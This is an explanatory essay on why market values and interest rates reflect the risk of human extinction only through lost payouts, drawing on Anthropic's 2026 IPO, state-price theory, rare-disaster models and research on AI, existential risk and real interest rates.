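# Why market value ignores human extinction

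## What a share price measures

A company's market value is the total price of its shares. It is what investors pay now for the money they expect the company to give its owners in future. After human extinction, there would be no owners to receive that money. Economists, lawyers and investors disagree about whether a share price can reflect the risk of human extinction at all, and about what a company's directors should do if it cannot.

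Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* cites a Reuters report that few companies, if any, had ever suggested their own product could lead to human extinction. Investors still bought 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The price closed at about $97 on 19 November 2026, the first day of trading. That put the market value at roughly $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion with the shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, according to The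 Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

The buyers' calm is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, so the filing did not give buyers a detailed forecast of catastrophe. The reported changes in their estimates in the weeks before the sale followed financial news. In early October, prospective buyers put a fair value at up to $2 trillion, The Paypers reports. They lowered it to $1.4 or $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to $1.2 or $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 6.4% in a single day.

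*The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026) calls buying the shares "both perverse and sensible". It argues that if fears of extinction are overblown, buyers will live to enjoy their gains, and if the fears are right, nothing will matter any more. This is nearly correct about the money, but a buyer who dies loses more than her shares. It also leaves out futures between business as usual and the end, in some of which people are alive and badly want their money. Which of these futures can affect a share price depends on how investors value a dollar they might not receive.

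### Dollars in good years and bad ones

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever the company pays out, mostly as dividends but sometimes through share buybacks or a sale to a larger firm. The amount depends on how the future turns out. Economists call each complete way the future could turn out, with a probability attached, a state of the world. They treat a share as a bundle of promises, each to pay a particular amount in one state. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu worked out the theory in the 1950s.

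The price investors will pay for each promise depends on how likely it is to pay out and how much they will want the money when it comes. Marginal utility is the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more dollar of consumption, and it generally falls as people grow richer. A dollar does more for someone short of food than for someone choosing between restaurants.

Suppose next year has an 80% chance of being a good year and a 20% chance of being a recession. A typical investor consumes $40,000 worth of goods this year and will consume $50,000 worth next year if it is good, or $32,000 worth if there is a recession. Assume her marginal utility is inversely proportional to her consumption, as textbooks commonly do, and that she has no other reason to prefer money now to money later. An extra dollar in the good year is then worth 40/50, or 0.8, of an extra dollar today, and an extra dollar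 in the recession is worth 40/32, or 1.25. She would therefore pay 80% of $0.80, or 64 cents, now for a dollar that arrives only in the good year, and 20% of $1.25, or 25 cents, for a dollar that arrives only in the recession.

These two amounts are state prices. A state price is what investors pay today for one dollar delivered only in a given state of the world. The recession dollar costs more than its 20% chance of arriving and the good-year dollar costs less than its 80% chance, because people are poorer in the recession. (The growth rates here are absurdly high; they keep the arithmetic clean.)

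Suppose two companies will each make a single payout next year and then close. One is a cruise line, which does well when people feel rich, and the other is a repair chain, which does well when people mend things instead of replacing them.

| | Payout in good year | Payout in recession | Average payout | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cruise line share | $400 | $100 | $340 | $281 |
| One repair chain share | $300 | $500 | $340 | $317 |

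The average payout is the same, but the repair chain's share costs $36 more because more of its payout comes when investors need money. A share price is therefore a sum of the payouts in each possible state of the world, weighted by how likely that state is and how much the people living in it need money, rather than a plain forecast of profits.

A trader can combine these shares to create an asset that pays only in a recession, even though nobody sells one directly. She buys four repair chain shares for $1,268 and sells three borrowed cruise line shares for $843, for a net cost of $425. In the good year she collects $1,200 and owes all of it to the lender of the borrowed shares. In the recession she collects $2,000, owes $300 and keeps $1,700. She has therefore paid 25 cents for each recession dollar, which is the state price. Economists can recover state prices from ordinary share prices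 this way, at least where there are enough different assets to combine. The method works only for states in which there is someone to pay and someone to be paid. No mix of shares pays anybody after extinction, so there is no market price from which to work out what a dollar delivered then is worth.

Real companies run for decades, and many buyers plan to sell their shares within a year. The price they get will be what next year's investors pay for the payouts that come after, so it still depends on those investors being alive.

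### Four futures

People who talk about catastrophe often conflate four futures that differ in whether they contain a claimant, meaning anyone who can collect on a share, bond, bet, insurance policy or court judgment.

If humanity goes extinct, no shareholder, heir, creditor or plaintiff survives. Economists often measure a society's welfare by adding up people's satisfaction from consumption over time, with later years counting for less. To distinguish extinction from an ordinary disaster, Andrew Leigh's lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) multiplies the satisfaction at each moment by a survival term, which equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A war or depression lowers consumption for a while but leaves the survival term at 1, whereas extinction changes it to 0 permanently.

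Extinction differs from extreme poverty because it leaves nobody to value money. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), an asset-pricing paper that AI agents wrote from Chen's outline, models extinction as zero consumption. In his human-written preface, Chen lists this among the agents' minor errors and says that consumption after extinction is better treated as undefined. The error matters more here than in his paper. If an extra dollar is worth more the less a person consumes, then someone consuming nothing would value it without limit, and extinction would wrongly appear to be the state in which investors want money most.

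A survivable catastrophe kills or impoverishes many people but leaves some who can hold and enforce claims. The Black Death killed around one in three Europeans, and the survivors inherited what the dead had owned. Such a state is like a very severe recession, because the claimants are poor. If the investor above had only $4,000 to consume, an extra dollar would be worth ten times what it is worth to her today, and a 1% chance of that state would give it a state price of 10 cents. Investors therefore have strong reason to pay more for assets that would still pay out in that state, and less for companies that would not. Leigh's lecture puts a collapse with no recovery in the same category as extinction, because the future is lost either way. The two differ for a share price, because a permanently poorer world still contains claimants, provided somebody maintains the share registers and runs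 the courts.

People might also live through a takeover and find that nobody honours their property. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) points out that "existential risk" includes more than extinction, since a superhuman AI with the wrong goals could leave humans alive but permanently disempowered. If whoever or whatever is in charge ignores share registers, a share pays as little as it would after extinction. Holders of tsarist bonds experienced a mild version of this in 1918, when the Bolshevik government repudiated Russia's debts. Former shareholders would still need to eat, so someone who fears a takeover, unlike someone who fears only extinction, has a reason to put part of her savings into things that are useful even if no court enforces property rights.

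Abundance differs from the other cases because claimants exist and the courts work, but money has lost most of its importance. If the same investor's consumption rises a hundredfold, an extra dollar is worth a hundredth of what it is worth today, so a 10% chance of this future gives a state price of a tenth of a cent. Shares could still keep their value, because the companies behind the boom might also pay out a hundred times as much, and under this particular assumption about marginal utility the two effects would cancel. Average consumption can also rise while the shareholder's falls. In the AI-written part of Chen's paper, the model economy's consumption rises by half while the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes a quarter less. The model assumes that marginal utility falls more steeply with wealth than in the examples above, so an extra dollar becomes about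 three times as valuable to that household, as it would in a very bad recession.

### One death and everyone's death

The certainty that every shareholder will die does not lower share prices, because shares can pass to other people. When a shareholder dies, her shares go to her heirs, or to her creditors if she dies in debt. If she has neither, the state generally takes them. Even an investor of ninety who cares only about herself can sell her shares to a buyer of thirty, who will pay for decades of payouts that the seller would not live to collect. Life insurance works because an insurer can pay a widow from the premiums of customers who are still alive. All these arrangements depend on other people surviving, so none of them works if humanity goes extinct.

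Growiec and Prettner express the contrast mathematically. Let *m* be the chance that a given person dies in a given year while humanity survives, and *M* the chance that humanity dies out in that year. They ask how much weight a person gives to satisfaction a year from now if the risk of death is her only reason to discount it. A wholly selfish person gives it a weight of (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), because she must survive both dangers to enjoy it, and dying from either is the same to her. The head of a family who values her descendants' consumption as much as her own, in a population where births replace deaths, gives it a weight of 1 − *M*, which doesn't depend on *m*. If *m* is 1% and *M* is 0.1%, the selfish person discounts next year's satisfaction by about 1.1% and the family head by 0.1%.

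Growiec and Prettner relax the strong assumption that people are perfectly devoted to their descendants. In one version, people value children only for the genes they share, a little under half, and the weight again includes part of *m*. Every version includes the extinction term *M* in full, since no number of children protects a family against extinction. The weight depends on the *M* that people believe in. Nobody can estimate it from past cases, so two equally sensible investors may hold very different figures.

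That model concerns what people care about, but a share can outlast its owner even if she cares about no one. Property law passes it on when she dies, and a thirty-year-old can buy it from a ninety-year-old without any family feeling for her. The claim would therefore survive its owner's death even if everyone were a complete egoist, and extinction would cancel it however devoted parents were to their children.

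Some argue that share prices reflect almost none of the loss from extinction. On this view, the dividends a company would no longer pay lower its share price, but the lives lost do not, because nobody could turn them into a claim. Others reply that fear of extinction would affect prices beforehand, because people who doubt they have a future save less and spend sooner, which raises the real interest rate (the return on lending after inflation). Still others want company boards to look beyond the share price and count shareholders' lives as well as their shares, because shareholders have an interest in staying alive.

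## The case that market value leaves extinction out

One equation shows how little a share price reflects the loss from extinction. It is derived from the conditions under which an investor would buy one more share. The cruise line and repair chain examples considered that decision in a world where humanity was certain to survive, but the equation allows for the possibility of extinction.

### Pricing a share when humanity might die out

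Suppose there are only two dates, now and a year from now. A typical investor consumes an amount *c*₀ now. If humanity survives the year, she will consume *c*₁, which is larger in a good year than in a recession. Her satisfaction from consuming an amount *c* is *u*(*c*), and *u*′(*c*) is her marginal utility. She is a little impatient, so she multiplies next year's satisfaction by β, a number slightly below 1. The extinction probability δ is the chance that humanity dies out before the second date. Her expected satisfaction over the two dates is

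*u*(*c*₀) + β{(1 − δ) E[*u*(*c*₁)] + δ*X*}

Here E is an average over the states of the world in which humanity survives, with each state weighted by its probability given survival. *X* is whatever number she assigns to a world in which everyone, including her, is dead.

She now considers buying one more share at price *P*. The share is small enough that buying it barely changes her consumption. It will pay her *d* dollars next year, and *d* varies from state to state. Each dollar she spends now is worth *u*′(*c*₀) to her, so she gives up *P* × *u*′(*c*₀) of satisfaction. In each surviving state she gains *d* dollars, each worth *u*′(*c*₁). After extinction she gains nothing, because *X* is the same no matter how many shares she held. Her expected gain is therefore β(1 − δ) E[*u*′(*c*₁) *d*].

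If the gain exceeded the cost, she and investors like her would keep buying and the price would rise. If it fell short, they would sell. The price settles where the two are equal:

*P* = β(1 − δ) E[*u*′(*c*₁) *d*] / *u*′(*c*₀)

This is the same weighted sum of payouts as before, but it covers only the futures in which humanity survives. β reduces the sum for impatience, and 1 − δ reduces it for the chance that nobody will be there to collect. *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (Barro, 2005) applies the same buying condition to a model economy in which the world may end. For a real company, *d* would include the price at which the investor could resell her share next year.

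### What reaches the price

An asset that pays only if humanity dies out has a *d* of zero in every future where humanity survives, so its price is zero whatever δ is. Ordinary insurance, by contrast, is worth more as the risk rises. Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300, so a promise to pay $300,000 after a fire is worth roughly $1,000 a year. If fires became twice as common, the promise would be worth about $2,000. A promise to pay $300,000 after extinction is worth nothing whether the chance of extinction is 1 in 300 or 1 in 2 because, as Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* points out, whoever made it would not be alive to pay.

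The factor 1 − δ is the same for every asset that pays in surviving futures. If δ is 10%, both shares lose a tenth of their value: the cruise line share falls from $281 to about $253 and the repair chain share from $317 to about $285. The repair chain share still costs about 13% more, so comparing the two prices would not reveal the change. In Barro's model, too, fear of the end of the world does not change the gap between the returns on shares and on safe bonds. Barro calls both assets "useless" in that event, so investors have no reason to swap one for the other.

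This result needs a qualification, because extinction may be more likely in some futures than in others. The model in the AI-written part of Chen's paper has a 1% chance each year of a sudden leap in AI productivity. If no such leap ends in extinction, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their annual dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If a fifth of the leaps end in extinction, these multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, so AI shares lose 23% of their value and other shares 10%. AI shares lose more because extinction in this model always replaces a boom, when AI companies would have paid out most. The factor 1 − δ still applies equally to both kinds of share, but booms now make up a smaller part of the surviving futures over which investors average. An observer would find it hard to tell these falls in value from those caused simply by a lower chance of a boom.

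The dividends lost to extinction can matter a great deal to share prices. In Barro's model, permanently raising the annual chance of the world ending from zero to 1% lowers the price of a share from 24.7 to 19.6 times annual earnings, a loss of about a fifth. The loss is much larger than 1% because the risk returns every year. A payout due in fifty years arrives only if humanity survives until then, and the chance of that is about 60%. Markets therefore don't ignore extinction altogether, at least when investors believe in the risk.

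### What does not reach it

The pricing equation contains *u*′, the extra satisfaction from another dollar, but it does not contain *u*, the satisfaction itself, or *X*. Suppose people discover that being alive is worth 100 more units of satisfaction at every level of consumption than they had realized. Extinction is now a much greater loss. But another dollar adds exactly as much satisfaction as it did before, so *u*′ is unchanged and share prices stay the same.

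In Barro's model, everyone lives on fruit, and a share is a claim on a tree's future crop. In a footnote, he considers a reform that takes every tree from its owner and hands the trees out again at random. People go on eating as much fruit as before, and the only harm is that nobody can count on keeping the tree they paid for. Yet a 1% chance of this reform affects asset prices as much as a 1% chance that the world ends, because shareholders lose their claims in either case.

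Investors presumably want to live, but they don't correct this by refusing to buy dangerous shares, because one investor's purchase makes almost no difference to what a company with billions of shares does. If she refuses, somebody else will buy the share. The derivation therefore held δ fixed while the investor made her purchase. If buying one share did raise the extinction probability by some amount, she would lose that amount times β(E[*u*(*c*₁)] − *X*), and her calculation would include the value of being alive.

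Economists call this free-riding, and it was part of the case for treating extinction as a market failure well before anyone was valuing AI companies. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to wipe out humanity. He also asked why people might fail to prevent extinction even when prevention is worth the money. He lists poor intuitions about very large and very small numbers, policymakers who plan only a few years ahead, neglect of future lives, and finally the market failure, in which a person who pays to reduce the risk gets "no perceptible benefit." Critch and Krueger (2020) reproduce this list in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Matheny concludes that human survival may require deliberate policies.

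Leigh's lecture extends the argument to countries, each of which would like the others to pay for safer laboratories and stronger controls on AI. It adds that people not yet born have the most to lose and cannot buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone to protect them.

Free-riding alone could also explain why too few people pay for a flood wall, but extinction differs because the loss never shows up in prices afterwards. When a town floods, its houses lose value, and the owners know how much they have lost. The problem is also worse for boards than for investors, because a single investor can reasonably treat δ as fixed, while the board of a powerful company may be able to change it. A board guided by the share price is following the valuations of investors who each left out how the company's actions affect their own survival.

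### A 2% gain for a one-point risk

Suppose the board of a company worth $1.5 trillion is considering a project that would raise all the company's future payouts by 2% if humanity survives, but would also add one percentage point to the probability of human extinction. There is no other extinction risk, and investors know and believe both figures.

The company's value is multiplied by 1.02 for the larger payouts and by 0.99 for the chance that nobody collects them. Since 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, its value rises by 0.98%, or about $15 billion, and a board that maximizes market value accepts. If the company kept the risk secret, investors would price in only the larger payouts, and the value would rise by the full $30 billion.

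The break-even gain is the one at which (1 + gain) × (1 − δ) = 1, so it equals δ/(1 − δ).

| Extinction probability the project adds | Break-even gain | In dollars, for a $1.5 trillion company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | $15.2 billion |
| 10% | 11.1% | $167 billion |
| 50% | 100% | $1.5 trillion |
| 90% | 900% | $13.5 trillion |

Under this rule, a board would accept a 50% chance of human extinction for a project that would more than double the company's payouts if humanity survives. However, the table assumes that the project leaves everyone else's consumption unchanged. If a project were large enough to make all investors much richer, each extra dollar of payout would be worth less to them, so the break-even gain would be higher.

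The same arithmetic limits what the board would pay for safety. If the company would be worth $1.5 trillion were humanity certain to survive, a 1% chance of extinction lowers its value to $1.485 trillion. The board would therefore pay at most $15 billion to remove that risk. A 1% chance of killing all of the world's roughly eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the board would pay at most about $190 per expected death avoided. US government agencies commonly use a figure of around $10 million.

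The board would also pay $15 billion to prevent a 1% chance of bankruptcy, if the bankruptcy would leave shareholders with nothing and its causes were unconnected with the wider economy. That risk would lower the company's value by the same 1%, so the $15 billion includes nothing extra for extinction. If the bankruptcy were more likely to come in a recession, when investors most want their money, the board would pay more to prevent it than to prevent human extinction.

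The project also lowers the value of every other company by 1%, because extinction would kill their shareholders too. None of that loss appears in the share price of the company that causes it.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Economists have studied how the fear of a survivable catastrophe affects prices, mainly because it might explain why shares have earned so much. American shares returned about 7% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while short-term government debt and similar safe loans returned 0.8%. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard model could account for a gap of at most about 0.4 percentage points.

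Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, added a rare crash to a model of investment returns. In one version, the crash has a 0.3% chance of happening each year and cuts output to half its normal level. With suitable assumptions about investors' patience and dislike of risk, the model produces a safe return of 0.9% and a return on shares 6.15 percentage points higher, both very close to the historical figures. Investors demand a high return on shares because shares would do badly just when investors were desperate for money.

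Many economists doubted that crashes of this size were common enough. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, counted 60 episodes across 35 countries in which output per person fell by at least 15%, or about 1.7 per country per century. The largest falls, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War, reached 64%. No such record exists for extinction, and the 1% in his earlier paper is just an illustration.

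The contrast with extinction depends on how fast marginal utility rises as people become poorer, which economists measure by a number called risk aversion. The examples in the first section used a risk aversion of 1, so halving someone's consumption doubled the value of a dollar to her. Barro's 2005 model uses 3, a common choice, which makes marginal utility proportional to 1/*c*³. Halving consumption then multiplies the value of a dollar by 2³, or eight, while extinction multiplies it by zero.

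The table compares a safe bond that pays $1 with a typical share that pays $1 in an ordinary year and 50 cents if the economy halves.

| | Ordinary year | Consumption halves | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each dollar | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Bond's payout × weight | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Share's payout × weight | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If one percentage point of probability moves from an ordinary year to extinction, both prices fall by 1%. If it moves to a year in which consumption halves, the bond's price rises by 7% and the share's by 3%. Both rise because people in this model try to save more when they fear a depression, and they can put their savings in either asset. The bond gains more because it is safer. The risk of a survivable catastrophe therefore changes the bond's price relative to the share's, unlike the risk of extinction.

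The prediction about shares does not always fit the record. In the United States, share prices fell relative to earnings early in both world wars and the Korean War. Barro explains this by arguing that investors also feared default or the loss of their property, which affects prices in the same way as the end of the world. Mehra and Prescott's 1988 response, *The equity risk premium*, rejects Rietz's solution. They objected that interest rates did not move as his theory implied when the danger of nuclear war rose and fell. Barro similarly replies that a nuclear war might halve the economy or end the world, and that these two fears push interest rates in opposite directions. The reply is fair but makes the theory hard to test, because nobody measured the two fears separately. The argument about extinction doesn't require Rietz to be right about the whole gap, only that people want money more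 when they are poor and have no use for it once they are dead.

A company's own market value can also be a bad guide to disasters that people survive. If halved consumption would wipe out a company, a 1% chance of it lowers the company's value by only 1%, the same as a 1% chance of extinction. By the arithmetic above, a company that would keep paying half its dividends might even gain value. But unlike with extinction, the harm to other people shows up elsewhere. A promise of a dollar if consumption halves costs 8 cents instead of 1, an insurer would charge heavily to cover the disaster, and the survivors could sue whoever was responsible.

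### Survivors, descendants and rivals

A dollar's value falls to zero only when no one is left to claim it. As survivors become poorer, a dollar becomes more valuable to each of them, reaching a thousand times its usual value when their consumption falls to a tenth of its former level. A catastrophe that spared a few investors might therefore seem to overturn the argument.

A catastrophe that leaves a few survivors makes little difference to share prices. If it has a 1% chance of happening and spares one person in a million at random, an investor has one chance in 100 million of living through it to collect. Even if she would value a dollar paid afterwards a thousand times more than usual, she would pay only a thousandth of a cent for it today. Someone with a well-stocked shelter who was confident of surviving would pay far more, but she would spend the money on tinned food rather than shares,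 because a company whose customers and staff are nearly all dead is unlikely to pay dividends.

A parent who loves her children has more to lose from extinction, but that loss is part of *u* and *X*, which the price leaves out. Her concern can also make her more patient, like the family head in Growiec and Prettner's model. Greater patience makes prices more sensitive to extinction, but only because investors put more weight on the dividends they would lose. In Barro's model, a yearly chance of extinction works just like extra impatience. If investors price shares at 25 times earnings, an annual risk of 1% lowers the price by a fifth, to about 20 times earnings. If they are patient enough to pay 50 times earnings, the same risk lowers it by a third, to about 33 times.

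Competition weakens even this restraint. Suppose the board believes that a rival will create the same one-point risk whatever it decides. The company is then worth 0.99 times its original value without the project and 0.99 × 1.02 times that value with it. The project adds nearly $30 billion instead of $15 billion, and the break-even gain falls from 1.01% to zero. If the board thinks the rival is only 80% likely to go ahead, its own decision adds a fifth of a point of risk, and a gain of 0.2% is enough to break even. Leigh describes a related pressure in which companies profit from making a technology more powerful, while much of the benefit of making it safer goes to their rivals and to future generations.

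A board has an obvious motive for believing that its rivals cannot be stopped, and if every board acts on that belief, it can become true. Suppose two companies are each worth $1.5 trillion, and a project would raise the payouts of any company that pursued it by only 0.5%. The first company to go ahead would create the one-point risk of extinction, and the second would add nothing to it. A board that expects the other to refuse will also refuse, because going ahead would multiply its company's value by 1.005 × 0.99, which is less than 1. A board that expects the other to go ahead will do so too, because it will face the risk either way and can gain the extra 0.5%. If both go ahead, each company will be worth about $7.6 billion less than if both had refused, so the boards will have failed even to maximize market value.

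## The case that fear of extinction shows in interest rates

People who doubt that they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save. If enough people feel this way, borrowers must offer higher real interest rates to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if investors expected AI to kill everyone, real interest rates in the bond market would rise long before it happened.

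The case is based on bonds because an interest rate compares the value of a dollar later with the value of a dollar now. The risk of extinction reduced the value of the cruise line and the repair chain by the same fraction, so the ratio of their prices did not reflect it. But a dollar in hand today loses nothing if humanity dies out next year. The risk therefore makes a dollar paid next year worth less relative to a dollar today, and the difference appears in published interest rates.

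### An equation for the real interest rate

Consider a bond that pays exactly $1 in a year's time, provided anyone is alive to receive it. By the pricing formula for shares, an investor will pay β(1 − δ) times the ratio of next year's marginal utility to this year's. Suppose she is sure that her consumption will grow at a rate *g* if humanity survives, and that her marginal utility is proportional to 1/*c*ᵞ, where γ is her risk aversion. The ratio is then 1/(1 + *g*)ᵞ. Write β as 1/(1 + ρ), so that ρ is the interest she would want merely for waiting. A bond that costs *P* and pays $1 earns an interest rate *r* for which 1 + *r* = 1/*P*, so

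1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)ᵞ / (1 − δ)

When ρ, *g* and δ are no more than a few percent, multiplying these factors gives almost the same answer as adding the percentages:

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Economists call the version without δ the Ramsey rule. People who expect to be richer later want to spend some of that money now. The rule's last term accounts for this, and γ measures how strong the preference is.

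Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 1.5% a year. With no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If investors come to believe in an extinction risk of 2% a year, the rate rises to 4.5%. The price of a bond that makes a single payment of $1,000 in thirty years then falls from about $472 to $259, a loss of 45%, while a one-year bond loses only 2%. The 45% loss equals the chance that humanity dies out within thirty years at that level of risk, because buyers won't pay for outcomes in which nobody is alive to collect the money.

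The rate has to rise because people cannot all act on the fear at once. Someone who wants to spend more today can sell her bonds, but the economy can't quickly produce many more goods, so somebody else must buy the bonds and spend less. Bond prices fall, which raises the rate, until enough people are willing to do that.

None of this contradicts the argument that prices leave out the value of lives, because the interest rate, like a share price, depends on δ but not on *u* or *X*. The higher rate reflects the same factor of 1 − δ as the share price, observed in a different market, so it is not a second penalty. Chow and colleagues add that the factor might be visible. If it is, governments and the public could learn how likely investors think extinction is, though they could not learn from any price how much investors mind.

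### Two readings of a low rate

Chow and colleagues consider two kinds of transformative AI. An "aligned" AI does what people want and makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, while an "unaligned" one wipes humanity out. Expecting either would raise the real interest rate. If γ is 1 and ρ is 1%, the rate rises from 3% to 31% when growth rises from 2% to 30%.

The argument first appeared in a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who pointed out that long-term real rates were far below such levels. The American thirty-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted a loss after inflation. In the post's data, real rates had never gone above 5%.

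They offered two explanations. Investors may be right that neither explosive growth nor extinction is likely in the next thirty to fifty years, in which case people who expect transformative AI within a decade should reconsider. Or investors may be badly wrong, in which case long-term bonds cost far too much. They estimated that betting against this mistake would earn at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone, though it would be difficult to collect on a correct forecast of extinction.

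Both explanations assume that expectations move rates as the equation predicts. Chow and colleagues tested the growth term, for which there is plenty of data. They used surveys from the firm Consensus Economics, which regularly asks professional forecasters in 89 countries what growth and inflation they expect over the next ten years. Where forecasters expected consumption to grow one percentage point faster, the real rate on inflation-linked bonds was 0.65 points higher, across 396 observations. In a larger sample of 1,704, for which the researchers subtracted expected inflation from the yields of ordinary bonds, the difference was only 0.19 points. The researchers put most trust in estimates that compared changes in the forecasts with changes in rates. Those estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53.

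So the link exists, but it looks about half as strong as the example with γ at 1 assumes, and growth forecasts accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. To remove noise, Chow and colleagues dropped cases in which a country's growth forecast jumped by more than half a point between surveys. They report that the results mostly hold when those cases are included, but the arrival of transformative AI would look like a sudden jump in expected growth. A further test, using patent announcements as surprise news about growth, was still in progress in November 2023.

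The growth term also has exceptions that the extinction term does not. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things, and Chow and colleagues discuss a version of this worry. If growth consists largely of new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar might stay as valuable to them however rich they become, and they would have no reason to spend early. The same holds if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. In both cases a boom would not change the real interest rate, but fear of extinction would still raise it, as it did in every model Chow and colleagues examined.

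### Do people who expect to die save less?

Nobody has tested the extinction term directly. In the forum post, Chow and colleagues report "essentially zero" existing evidence on real rates and existential risk, so they use evidence about people who learned something about their own chances of survival.

In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment reached some places earlier than others. Where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers gave them accurate information about life expectancy, which many had underestimated. In the United States, people who found out early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

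These studies are good evidence that people respond to their own life expectancy, and two of the three are close to experiments. They are weaker evidence about bonds. Someone who expects to die young has a reason to skip a degree, which she can't pass on, but she can leave a bond to her children. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a perfectly devoted family head ignores her own risk of death and responds only to humanity's. If real people resemble her, studies of individual illness understate how much they would react to extinction risk. The studies could also overstate it, because patients believe their diagnoses, while most people have never estimated the risk of extinction.

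The Cold War is a closer parallel because millions of people then thought that everyone they knew might die together. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod compared the American private saving rate over time with opinion polls about nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' published judgment of how close the world is to catastrophe. In 1990 he found that, among 19 rich countries, those whose citizens were more afraid of nuclear war tended to save less. He and the political scientist Bruce Russett then used a 1990 survey of 431 Americans to test whether more fearful individuals also saved less.

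Chow and colleagues describe the results inconsistently. Their forum post says that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, but their later paper says that in the American studies greater fear went with higher saving. The title of Russett and Slemrod's 1993 article, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, supports the forum post, at least for the survey.

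Even so, these studies are weak evidence. In a sample of 19 countries, two or three unusual ones can create or remove a correlation. The American saving rate changed over four decades, but so did taxes, pensions and the age of the population. People who tell a pollster that nuclear war is likely may differ from their neighbours in income or temperament, and either could affect how much they save. They might also save less because they expect to survive a war but lose their savings. None of the studies measured interest rates.

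Share prices during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962 suggest that investors were thinking about destruction that some people would survive. According to a study that Chow and colleagues cite, American companies lost more of their value if their headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. An investor who expected everyone to die would have had no reason to prefer a company in Seattle to one in Miami.

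### Saving for the futures with survivors

That distinction matters because fear of a survivable catastrophe pushes interest rates down. The equation above assumes investors know how fast consumption will grow. If they are unsure, they save more to protect themselves against bad years, and the rate falls, in the standard case by ½γ² times the variance of growth.

The two fears can have exactly offsetting effects on the price of a safe bond. In the earlier example, moving one percentage point of probability from an ordinary year to one in which consumption halves raised the price by 7%. Moving seven points to extinction would lower it by 7%. An investor who believed in both dangers would pay the same for the bond as an investor who believed in neither. People who worry about AI generally worry about more than extinction, so it is hard to infer their fears from a single interest rate.

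Another objection is that fear of extinction would not lead rational people to save less. A card player in a losing position should assume that the next card will be the one she needs, since her choice makes no difference otherwise. By the same reasoning, someone who fears extinction should plan for the futures in which she survives, when she will be glad of her savings. Savings do benefit her only if she survives, and the pricing formula already accounts for this. But the card player loses nothing by making her assumption, whereas the saver gives up a meal or a holiday that she could certainly enjoy now. If she has a 90% chance of dying next year, she gives that up for a one-in-ten chance of spending the money. She would save as much as before only if she treated her survival as certain.

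Many people may well behave that way, out of habit or because they avoid thinking about it. Chow and colleagues reply that rates would still respond if ordinary savers were short-sighted but professional investors were not. That is true in principle, but the response would then depend entirely on professionals believing in the risk and being willing to sell bonds because of it.

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person who is richer after a boom, but a boom may not make everyone richer. An office worker who expects AI to take her job while the economy triples in size has good reason to save. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues answer that wealthy investors dominate asset prices, so if an elite expects great wealth, its wish to spend early will set the rate. This assumes that the elite can borrow against wealth it does not yet have. Their later paper also describes economies in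 which people cannot borrow freely, where the rate depends on whoever most wants to save. In the simplest such economy, the rate still rises with growth and with the risk of extinction, but from a lower starting point.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gets much higher interest rates by assuming that workers prepare for AI to replace them. In his model, AI eventually takes over all human work, and each household receives a share of the AI's earnings based on how much capital, such as factories and equipment, the household owns when the AI arrives. Every household therefore tries to build up capital beforehand. Lending money earns interest but no share of the AI's earnings, so borrowers must offer far more interest than usual to attract lenders.

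The table gives real interest rates in the model's first year. Maresca took his estimates of when transformative AI might arrive from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. In the rows without a race, AI speeds up growth, but every household keeps its share of labour income regardless of its wealth.

| | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's dates, no race | 3.05% | 7.21% |
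| Cotra's dates, race for capital | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus dates, no race | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus dates, race for capital | 16.34% | 12.47% |

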